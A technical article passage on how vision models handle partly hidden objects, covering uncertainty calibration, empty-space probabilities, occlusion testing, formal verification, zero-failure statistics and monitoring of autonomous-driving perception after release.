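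*Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* describes a pedestrian detector trained on human labels of each pedestrian's estimated full extent, so the network had to guess the size of any hidden part. The correlation between the occlusion level and the predicted variance of the width ranged from 0.03 to 0.50 across the detector's nine standard box sizes. Even a correlation of 0.50 means that the occlusion level accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the predicted variance. The estimates were also not comparable between box sizes, so a hidden pedestrian could get a lower uncertainty than a visible one.

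*Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) tested a detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. With traffic lights and signs excluded, the predicted uncertainty was 34% lower for visible objects than for occluded ones before calibration, and 40% lower afterwards. Calibration also corrected a large overall overestimate of uncertainty. Before calibration, 99% of the true values fell within one $\sigma$ of the prediction, instead of the expected 68%.

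A 1.7-fold increase in estimated uncertainty for occluded objects shows that uncertainty rises with occlusion, but the increase is enough only if the actual errors grow by the same factor. Suppose the errors are three times as large for occluded objects as for visible ones, and the estimates for visible objects are right. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range that should contain 68% of the true values contains only about 42% for occluded objects.

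Lidar detectors show similar patterns. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018), the corners of a vehicle's bounding box that faced the sensor had lower predicted uncertainty than the hidden corners, but this uncertainty had little relation to detection accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) found a clearer relation in a newer detector, whose average position error rose from 0.129 to 0.488 as predicted uncertainty increased. It cautions that the estimate indicates general difficulty but does not predict the error for each object, partly because of occlusion.

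Some of the apparent effect of occlusion on uncertainty may be an effect of distance, if distant cars are also more often behind other cars. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that uncertainty correlates with distance much more strongly in lidar detections than in camera detections. A fair test would compare visible and hidden objects at the same distance.

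Uncertainty estimates can be accurate on average but unreliable for occluded objects. *MonoLoco* (2019), a program that estimates how far away pedestrians are, produced intervals that contained the true distance for 84% of the pedestrians in its test. Its predicted uncertainty increased for two occluded pedestrians in an example image, but neither result shows how often the intervals contain the true distance for occluded pedestrians in general. For now, a high predicted uncertainty is a good reason to leave a wider margin around an occluded pedestrian, but the margin should not be calculated from its exact value.

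### Snow, fog and a new city

Research on other kinds of distribution shift suggests what to expect when the occluders are unfamiliar. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared uncertainty methods on test images damaged with blur, noise and similar effects. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but lost much of its advantage on damaged ones, and ensembles held up best overall.

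*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests calibration on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Its method adjusts the correction for each object according to how familiar the object's features are. A density model, fitted to the features of correct detections in the training data, supplies a familiarity score $z$. The temperature for each object is then

$$T(z) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma \tanh(s z)\bigr]$$

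where $s$ is fitted to the calibration data and $\gamma$ limits the adjustment. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the temperature can change by at most 20% in either direction, so one extreme score can't distort the confidence too much.

The next table gives the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of a lidar detector, with separate corrections for each type of object. The damaged data simulate snow, fog, motion blur and sensor faults.

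| Correction | Normal data | Damaged data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Temperature scaling with density | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Platt scaling | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Platt scaling with density | 2.2% | 6.8% |

After Platt scaling, the calibration error was three times as high on damaged data as on normal data, so a calibration result from clear weather does not carry over to snow. Even so, the detector with Platt scaling was better calibrated on damaged data than the uncorrected detector was on normal data. Adding density made little difference on average.

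The published error of temperature scaling in snow falls from 14.5% to 7.3%, a much larger benefit, but the 7.3% is probably a misprint because the average given for the same column implies about 14.6%. Density did help with the uncertainty about a box's position in snow. The average gap between the stated and actual share of true positions within the predicted range fell from 4.5 to 2.2 percentage points. But the gap grew from 7.6 to 8.9 points when the simulated fault was a spatial misalignment of the sensor data.

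The method helped more in a new city. A camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston had an error of 5.1% in Singapore with isotonic regression, and 3.6% when the correction also used density. Ensembles did poorly, unlike in the 2019 results. Even on normal data, an ensemble of six lidar detectors had an error of 16.0%, slightly worse than a single uncorrected detector. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of merging boxes from several detectors in crowded scenes, a problem that classifiers don't have.

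Density, like other measures of familiarity, may help little with half-hidden people, because they are common in ordinary street data. It is more likely to help with an unusual occluder, such as a type of fence absent from the training data.

### The probability that a space is empty

Calibrated detections are not enough to determine where a car may drive. Riedlinger (2023), in *Methods and Applications of Uncertainty Quantification for Object Recognition*, explains that a detector treats regions as background when their confidence falls below a threshold. A car may therefore have three bounding boxes that are each right 90% of the time, but no probability that the road between them is free.

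Semantic segmentation networks assign a label, such as "road", to each pixel, but multiplying the pixels' probabilities doesn't give a reliable probability for a whole region. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 0.999 probability of being road, and the pixels are treated as independent, the probability that the whole region is road is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. This is far too low, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing.

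Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, propose a network that predicts a density of object centres, $\lambda$, at every point of the image. Adding up the density over a region $A$ gives the expected number of centres there. With the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting events, the probability that the region contains no centre is

$$P(\text{no centre in } A) = \exp\Bigl(-\int_A \lambda(u)\,du\Bigr)$$

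If the expected number is 0.05, the region is free of centres with a probability of about 0.95. For an image with object centres at $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the part of the training loss that concerns the density is

$$\int \lambda(u)\,du - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \lambda(u_i)$$

The first term penalises predicting objects everywhere, and the second rewards a high density where there is an object. A network that could output only a constant density would do best by predicting the average number of objects per image.

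A region that doesn't contain an object's centre can still contain part of the object, such as the side of a lorry. A second version therefore also predicts the size of each object and calculates the probability that no box overlaps the region. Riedlinger and colleagues tested both versions on random regions of street images from German cities. The table gives the ECE for three network designs on regions of 1,000 pixels, about 0.05% of an image.

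| Network | Segmentation, pixel by pixel | No object centre | No overlap with any box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.225 | 0.003 | 0.084 |
| HRNet | 0.144 | 0.002 | 0.105 |
| SegFormer | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.074 |

The very low errors are for a question that matters less to a driver than whether any part of an object is in the way. On the latter question, the average error is 0.07 to 0.11. With a braking threshold of about 0.001, as in the parked van example, an error that large could easily lead to the wrong action.

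Ordinary detectors had an ECE of 0.99 in the same study. Most small random regions in street images contain no object, so an error this large can arise only if the calculated probabilities of empty space are close to 0. A car using such probabilities would stop everywhere. The error therefore does not mean that the detectors mistook occupied road for empty road, but it does show that their scores cannot simply be converted into a probability of empty space.

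A low ECE doesn't show that the new probabilities are useful, either, because a model that always gave the overall share of free regions would score 0. Random regions also include many easy ones, such as sky and walls, so the average may understate the errors beside parked vans. The network cannot learn from the images how often a hidden region contains a child, because nobody can label a child who is completely out of sight.

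The new networks also detected objects less accurately, with a mean average precision of 49 to 55, compared with 57 and 59 for two established detectors. The new networks estimate only aleatoric uncertainty, although engineers could combine them with a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty. The Poisson model also treats objects as independent of one another, even though two cars cannot occupy the same space.

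### What the corrections need to know in advance

Recalibrating on data like those the system will meet is useful when engineers know in advance what will hide the objects. If a camera sits behind a wire fence, for example, they can collect and label pictures taken through that fence. But a single correction still averages over visible and hidden objects. If half of the new images show hidden objects, the correction in the first example would change a confidence of 0.9 to 0.70, which is too low for visible objects and too high for hidden ones.

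Weighted conformal prediction can adapt to a new mix of images without new labels. It weights each calibration image by how common such images are in use, divided by how common they are in the calibration set. Suppose hidden objects appear in 100 of 1,000 calibration images but in half of the images in use. Each calibration image with a hidden object then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The method uses the weighted scores to set the new limit.

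Engineers must know or estimate the new mix, and the calibration set must contain every kind of image that occurs in use, because a missing kind can't be given a weight. The weighting also assumes that the relationship between images and correct labels hasn't changed, which is false if the same view of a van hides a child more often near a school. Uneven weights make the result less precise, and in this example the 1,000 images are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones. The guaranteed coverage is still an average over visible and hidden objects.

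Adaptive conformal methods do not need to know how the data will change. They adjust the permitted failure rate after each answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. Lowering the rate makes the next sets larger. Over a long period, about one set in ten misses the right label, however the data drift.

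This method needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A parcel depot may find out when a parcel reaches the wrong address, but after a car passes a van, its system usually receives no confirmation of whether somebody was standing behind the van. A good long-run rate can also hide poor results at some occlusion levels, unless the method adjusts a separate rate for each level.

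## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Before release, developers can test a model on images for which they know the right answer. After release they seldom learn the right answer, so most evidence about how a model handles partly hidden objects has to come from tests. The results may not predict how the model behaves in use, because the test images may differ from those it later receives or be too few to reveal rare failures.

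### A test procedure for occlusion

1. List the occluders expected in use. For a street camera these might be parked vans, hedges, umbrellas, other pedestrians and dirt on the lens. Recordings from the actual site are the best source, because a list made at a desk will leave some out.
2. Vary the type of occluder, its position and the hidden share of the object separately. Measure the hidden share in the same way throughout.
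3. For each type, plot accuracy and calibration error against the occlusion level. For a detector, also plot the share of objects it finds.
4. Report the worst group next to the average.
5. Fix the pass marks before anyone runs the test. A team that has already seen a result of 66% can easily persuade itself that 65% is enough.

With 400 images in a group and an accuracy near 80%, chance can move the result by about four percentage points either way. Six types of occluder at five levels make 30 groups, or 12,000 images. The lowest of the 30 results will be low partly by chance. Even if the true accuracy were 80% in every group, the worst group would score about 76%, so engineers should retest it on fresh images before redesigning anything.

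### Where accuracy collapses

The occlusion results in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (June 2026) show why a test needs several levels of difficulty. The program estimates which way an object faces, and an estimate within 30 degrees of the truth counts as correct. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as a black rectangle grew to cover 40% of the box around the object, but dropped to 44.0% at 70% coverage and 20.4% at 80%.

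An engineer who tested only at 0% and 40% and extrapolated in a straight line would expect 69.8% at 80%. The actual figure is close to what guessing would achieve. Choosing the compass direction at random, with the vertical right, would succeed about one time in six.

The steep part of the curve probably starts at a different level of occlusion for other models. This model was trained on images with one or two covered patches, each hiding 5–30% of the picture, so its training included moderate occlusion but never 80%.

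The same study compared the program with two versions of a competing program, Orient Anything, on OccludedPASCAL3D+, an existing collection of photographs with more realistic occluders added. Here the levels are the share of the object that is hidden.

| Program | Not hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The study's own program | 79.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 63.0% |
| Orient Anything V1, trained partly on real photographs | 78.4% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 64.5% |
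| Orient Anything V2 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.6% |

The models' ranking at the highest level of occlusion is the reverse of their ranking on unobstructed objects. The comparison somewhat favours the two rivals, because both had trained on a collection that overlaps with the test photographs, and V2 used larger images. Still, a buyer who chose the top model in the first column would get the weakest of the three for mostly hidden objects. In IRUO, however, models kept nearly the same order at every level. A good ranking on clear images is therefore a helpful sign, but it does not replace testing on partly hidden objects.

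### Artificial and real occluders

A computer can paste an occluder into a picture in a fraction of a second, and the engineer knows exactly which pixels it hides. Kassaw and colleagues tested whether such pictures can replace pictures with real occluders. They covered IRUO's unobstructed objects with white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, zebra-print boxes, and objects cut out of other photographs. They then had six rankings of the 14 models, one for each of these five types of occluder and one for the real occluders.

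They compared the rankings with the Friedman test. For $n$ rankings of $k$ models, with $R_j$ the sum of the ranks that model $j$ received, it computes

$$Q = \frac{12}{n\,k\,(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - 3n(k+1)$$

With six rankings of 14 models, $Q$ averages 13 if the rankings are random and reaches 78 if all six are identical. $Q$ was 71.0 for objects up to 50% hidden and 65.5 for those more than 50% hidden. Random rankings would give values this high less than once in 100 million trials.

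$Q$ could be high even if the ranking with real occluders differed from the others, because five of the six rankings come from artificial occluders. In the published rankings for mostly hidden objects, the rank correlation with the real ranking (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) is about 0.95 for black boxes, 0.81 for pasted objects and 0.63 for zebra print. Black boxes predicted the real order better than more realistic objects did. However, ViT-B came last with every artificial type, including black boxes, but eighth and eleventh with real occluders.

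Error rates carry over much less well than rankings. The next table gives accuracy on objects that are more than 50% hidden.

| Model | Real occluders | Black boxes | Pasted objects | Zebra print |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 59.7% | 78.9% | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| DeiT-B | 57.4% | 74.8% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| VGG-16 | 43.0% | 51.8% | 48.0% | 40.1% |

No single factor converts a model's error rate behind black boxes into its error rate behind real occluders. Swin-B's error rate nearly doubles, from 21% behind black boxes to 40% behind real occluders, while VGG-16's rises only from 48% to 57%. DeiT-B, by contrast, makes many more errors behind zebra print than behind real occluders. Zebra is one of IRUO's 23 labels, so the stripes may have counted as evidence for that label.

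Part of the gap may come from the scenes in the pictures. The artificial set starts from objects with nothing in front of them, while objects that really are hidden probably stand in more crowded scenes, which can be difficult for other reasons. IRUO's labels also don't distinguish a cat behind another cat from a cat behind a suitcase, so the dataset can't be used to test whether the first is harder to recognise.

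The type of artificial occluder matters in medicine too. Ho, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Tool*, tested seven models that outline polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, in 636 colonoscopy pictures. They either pasted a surgical instrument over the polyp or cut out a plain rectangle. The score compares the predicted area $P$ with the true area $T$:

$$\frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

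The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect outline. When at most 20% of the polyp was hidden, scores were nearly the same with instruments as with cut-outs. At 40–60%, the three general models averaged 0.649 with instruments and 0.799 with cut-outs, and the four medical models averaged 0.520 and 0.631. Testing only at low levels of occlusion would not have revealed this difference.

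Neither figure is known to hold in a real operation. Unlike a real instrument, a pasted one casts no reflections and doesn't press on the tissue. But a real recording cannot show exactly what an instrument hides, so Ho and colleagues had to create the occlusion themselves to know the right answer.

Their results also depend on whether the hidden part of the polyp counts. The scores above compare predictions with the visible part only, and the general model SAM 3 scored best on this measure at the highest level on all three sets of pictures. When the hidden part was included, the medical model MedSAM2 was best on all three. MedSAM, another medical model, scored 0.640 on one set for the whole polyp but 0.302 for the visible part, because much of the area it marked was instrument. A pass mark therefore has to specify the measure as well as the score. A robot that must avoid an instrument needs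 the visible outline, while a surgeon planning a cut may want an estimate of the whole growth.

Artificial occluders work well for comparing models and for finding the level of occlusion at which accuracy falls sharply. Predicting the error rate in use requires pictures of real occluders from the place where the model will be used. About 400 of these pictures are enough to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal an error rate twice as high as the artificial test suggested.

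### Searching for the worst position

Placing occluders at random measures a model's average behaviour, while a worst-case test is a search for the position that does the most harm. The simplest way to find it is to slide a patch across the picture and run the model at each position. A 56 by 56 pixel patch has 28,561 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Moving the patch eight pixels at a time reduces this to 484, which take about 2.4 seconds to test if the model needs five milliseconds per image.

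Suppose a patch that hides part of a picture changes the model's label at 1% of the possible positions in every picture. A test that places the patch at random then gives an error rate of 1%, while a test that searches for the worst position finds a harmful one in every picture. A leaf that blows past a camera will seldom stop at a harmful position. But as a car approaches a traffic sign, a lamp post may move across its view of the sign and pass through many positions. An attacker can also search for a harmful position and put a sticker there.

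A search for harmful positions gives engineers a picture to study if it finds one, but finding none proves little, because another colour, another shape or a position between two of those tested might still change the label.

### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that no position changes the label. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, presented what they believe to be the first such method for occlusion. Let $F(x)$ be the network's label for an image $x$, and $\gamma(x,a,b)$ the same image with a patch at position $(a,b)$. The network is robust on this image if

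$$F(\gamma(x,a,b)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every position } (a,b)$$

Positions between pixels also count. If a black patch covers half of a pixel whose brightness is 0.6, the pixel's brightness becomes 0.3.

OccRob places a small extra network in front of the one under test. The extra network takes the position of a patch and produces the picture with the patch covering part of it. A solver then searches for a position that makes the tested network choose a different label. Unless it runs out of time, the solver either returns a covered picture that gets a different label or proves that none exists.

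The difficulty comes from the network's ReLUs, units that pass on a positive value and replace a negative one with zero. Each can be on or off, so 600 of them allow up to $2^{600}$ combinations. Guo, Zhou and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in all cases as networks grow.

The networks tested with OccRob had 70 to 1,300 ReLUs. One test used a network with 600 ReLUs, 30 pictures of handwritten digits, and a patch of 5 by 5 pixels that covered about 3% of each picture. When the patch could change each covered pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, OccRob proved the network robust on 25 pictures, in about two minutes each. With changes of up to 40%, the network was robust on only eight, and each proof took nearly six minutes.

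Later tools handle larger networks. *ModelVerification.jl* (2024) describes a test of networks with up to nine convolutional and two further layers on 100 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A black block of 6 by 6 pixels hid about 3.5% of each picture. Its position was random, so it is unclear whether the result is a proof for every position.

Many current tools use bound propagation. The simplest version calculates a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. The proof is complete if these limits show that the true label's score stays above every other score. But the limits can be too wide. Let $u$ be any number from 0 to 1, and suppose that the true label's lead is $1.6 - (v+w)$, with $v = u$ and $w = 1-u$. The lead is always 0.6, but the method uses only the fact that $v$ and $w$ each lie between 0 and 1, so its lower limit is −0.4 and the proof fails. Splitting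 the range of $u$ at 0.5 raises the lower limit to 0.1 in each half, and the proof succeeds. Large networks may need a huge number of such splits.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared seven tools on rented computers with at most 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with splitting and accepts most kinds of network, including transformers. Several tools entered the vggnet16 benchmark, so verifiers are now being tried on networks of about VGG-16's size, but this does not show that they can prove such a network safe wherever a patch is placed on the image.

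Memory is a major limit on bound propagation. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the calculation normally has to fit on a single processor, and the weights alone of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about four gigabytes. The study tests ways of spreading the calculation over several processors.

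*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) finds that verifying robustness to occlusion becomes easier for one simplified type of network if every hidden pixel has the same colour. This assumption fits a strip of tape better than a bush, which varies in colour.

Another option is to accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) takes this approach with networks that label every pixel. The method's running time depends mainly on how fast the network processes an image. But the paper tested darkened pixels, so its results don't directly cover occlusion.

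Even a complete proof covers only one picture and one kind of patch. It also proves that the label stays the same, which is not always desirable. If a patch hides the first digit of a speed limit sign, the visible part doesn't justify the label "70". For now, formal proofs suit small networks with a narrow task, while developers of street scene classifiers have to rely mainly on testing.

### What a clean test run proves

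Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases. The probability that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the upper limit on the rate to about $4.7/n$, so they then need about 4,700 trials to claim a rate below 0.1%.

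The trials must be independent. If 3,000 frames come from 30 short videos in which hardly anything changes, they provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10% even if no failures occur. The trials must also include enough of the cases being assessed. If only 100 of 3,000 test images show partly hidden objects, a test with no failures limits the failure rate on those objects to about 3%.

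A pass is weak evidence if the team repeats the test until the system passes. Suppose passing requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, and if a team submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Each attempt needs fresh images, or at least a stricter pass mark.

A zero-failure rule can also reject good systems. A system that fails in 0.05% of cases, half the permitted rate, passes the test about 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures separates good systems from bad ones more reliably, but it costs more.

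### Simulation and fleet mileage

Nobody can wait for a million children to step out from behind vans, so developers simulate them. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene with small changes and record exactly what was visible at each moment. To turn the results into a failure rate for use, engineers also need to know how often each kind of scene occurs:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\; P(\text{failure} \mid s)$$

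Here $s$ runs over the kinds of scene, $P(s)$ is how common each kind is, and the last term is the failure rate in that kind of scene. Suppose a child steps out from behind one parked van in 100,000, and the simulated car hits 2% of these children. The estimated rate is then one collision per five million vans. If real children are harder to detect than simulated ones, and the car would hit 10% of them, the true rate is one per million. Running more simulations would make the 2% more precise but would not correct this error.

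A scene left off the list adds nothing to the sum, however common it is. Uber's software in Tempe did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Developers who overlook such pedestrians when writing the software may well leave them out of the simulator too.

Results from simulation can also differ from results on real recordings. In He's simulated grocery scenes, the confidence of the detector Grounding DINO stayed flat as the target disappeared, while on real video it fell from 0.73 to 0.53. The two tests differed in more than realism, but the simulated result alone would not have predicted the drop on video.

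The choice of comparison is also a problem. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors. Koopman objected that the reference driver in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision reacts only to a visible danger, whereas a careful person would have slowed down earlier.

Fleet mileage avoids most of these assumptions because the streets and the people are real, but serious crashes are rare. On US roads, roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower, according to the $3/n$ rule. That would take 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, 1,000 days, and their software will have changed many times by then.

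Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times without a death, but this record is weak evidence that the software was safe. Even if each trip counts as an independent trial of the same software, the record shows only, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below about one in 17,000 trips. Human operators were also there to take over, so the record depended on them as well as on the software.

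Less serious crashes are more frequent and give an earlier signal, but a system that has few minor collisions does not necessarily have few fatal ones. Comparisons with human drivers should also cover similar roads, hours and weather. A fleet that avoids snow and freeways should have fewer crashes than the average driver even if its software drives no better. An average per mile also doesn't show results for the groups that matter here, such as partly hidden pedestrians. A car can cover thousands of miles of open road without passing a child behind a van, so mileage near schools and parked vehicles would be more informative than the total.

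### Checks after release

Some of the missing evidence can come only from use. The safest way to collect it is a silent trial, in which the new software processes real images but its answers have no effect. The British silent trial of Google's mammography system showed, before the system influenced anyone's care, that its decision threshold needed resetting. Silent trials suit screening better than driving, because if the software would have braked but the car drove on, the recording cannot show what would have happened had the car braked.

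Engineers can also run the old and new software on the same images and inspect those where the outputs differ. This reduces labelling, but it misses every partly hidden person whom both versions fail to detect.

In a staged rollout, a few units get the new software first. Suppose it has a fault that appears at one parked van in 10,000. Fifty cars that each pass 100 vans a day will pass 30,000 in six days, which gives a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. They would produce about three failures in that time, compared with about 120 for a fleet of 2,000 cars. A staged rollout works only if somebody notices the failures, so it is much better at revealing hard braking than a missed pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

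After release, engineers should track results separately by occlusion level. Suppose a model is right on 95% of fully visible objects and 60% of partly hidden ones. If the share of partly hidden objects rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy drops from 91.5% to 84.5%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each group. An easier mix of images can also mask falling accuracy on partly hidden objects.

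Tracking by level requires people to label a sample of the images with the right answers. Because hidden objects are a minority, the sample should contain more of them than a random one would. For video, later frames can help. When a woman walks out from behind a van, a program can trace her path backwards and check whether the detector found her while only her arm was visible. This doesn't work for people who never emerge.

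Failures found in use are valuable for training and for later tests, but a collection of failures cannot show how common they are. Engineers need a random sample of inputs from use to estimate that. They also have to keep some failures out of the training data for the later tests, because a model will probably get an image right if it has trained on it.

Every update needs a new test, because a change that helps on average can do harm in one group. Suppose a new version corrects 40 errors on 1,000 images of partly hidden objects and makes 25 new ones. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If 20 of the 25 new errors involve people behind hedges, the update has created a dangerous weakness that only a comparison by image or by type of occluder will reveal. Waymo's school bus recall shows that updates also need to be checked in use. The company reported that an update had fixed every car,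 but most of the incidents under investigation happened after that update.

A failure-free record from the old version also loses much of its value. Strictly, the number of trials, $n$, in the $3/n$ rule restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested different software. Engineers can argue that most of the evidence still applies after a small change, for instance if the new version gives the same answers on a large set of stored images. That argument is weakest for rare occluders, because the stored images contain few examples of them.
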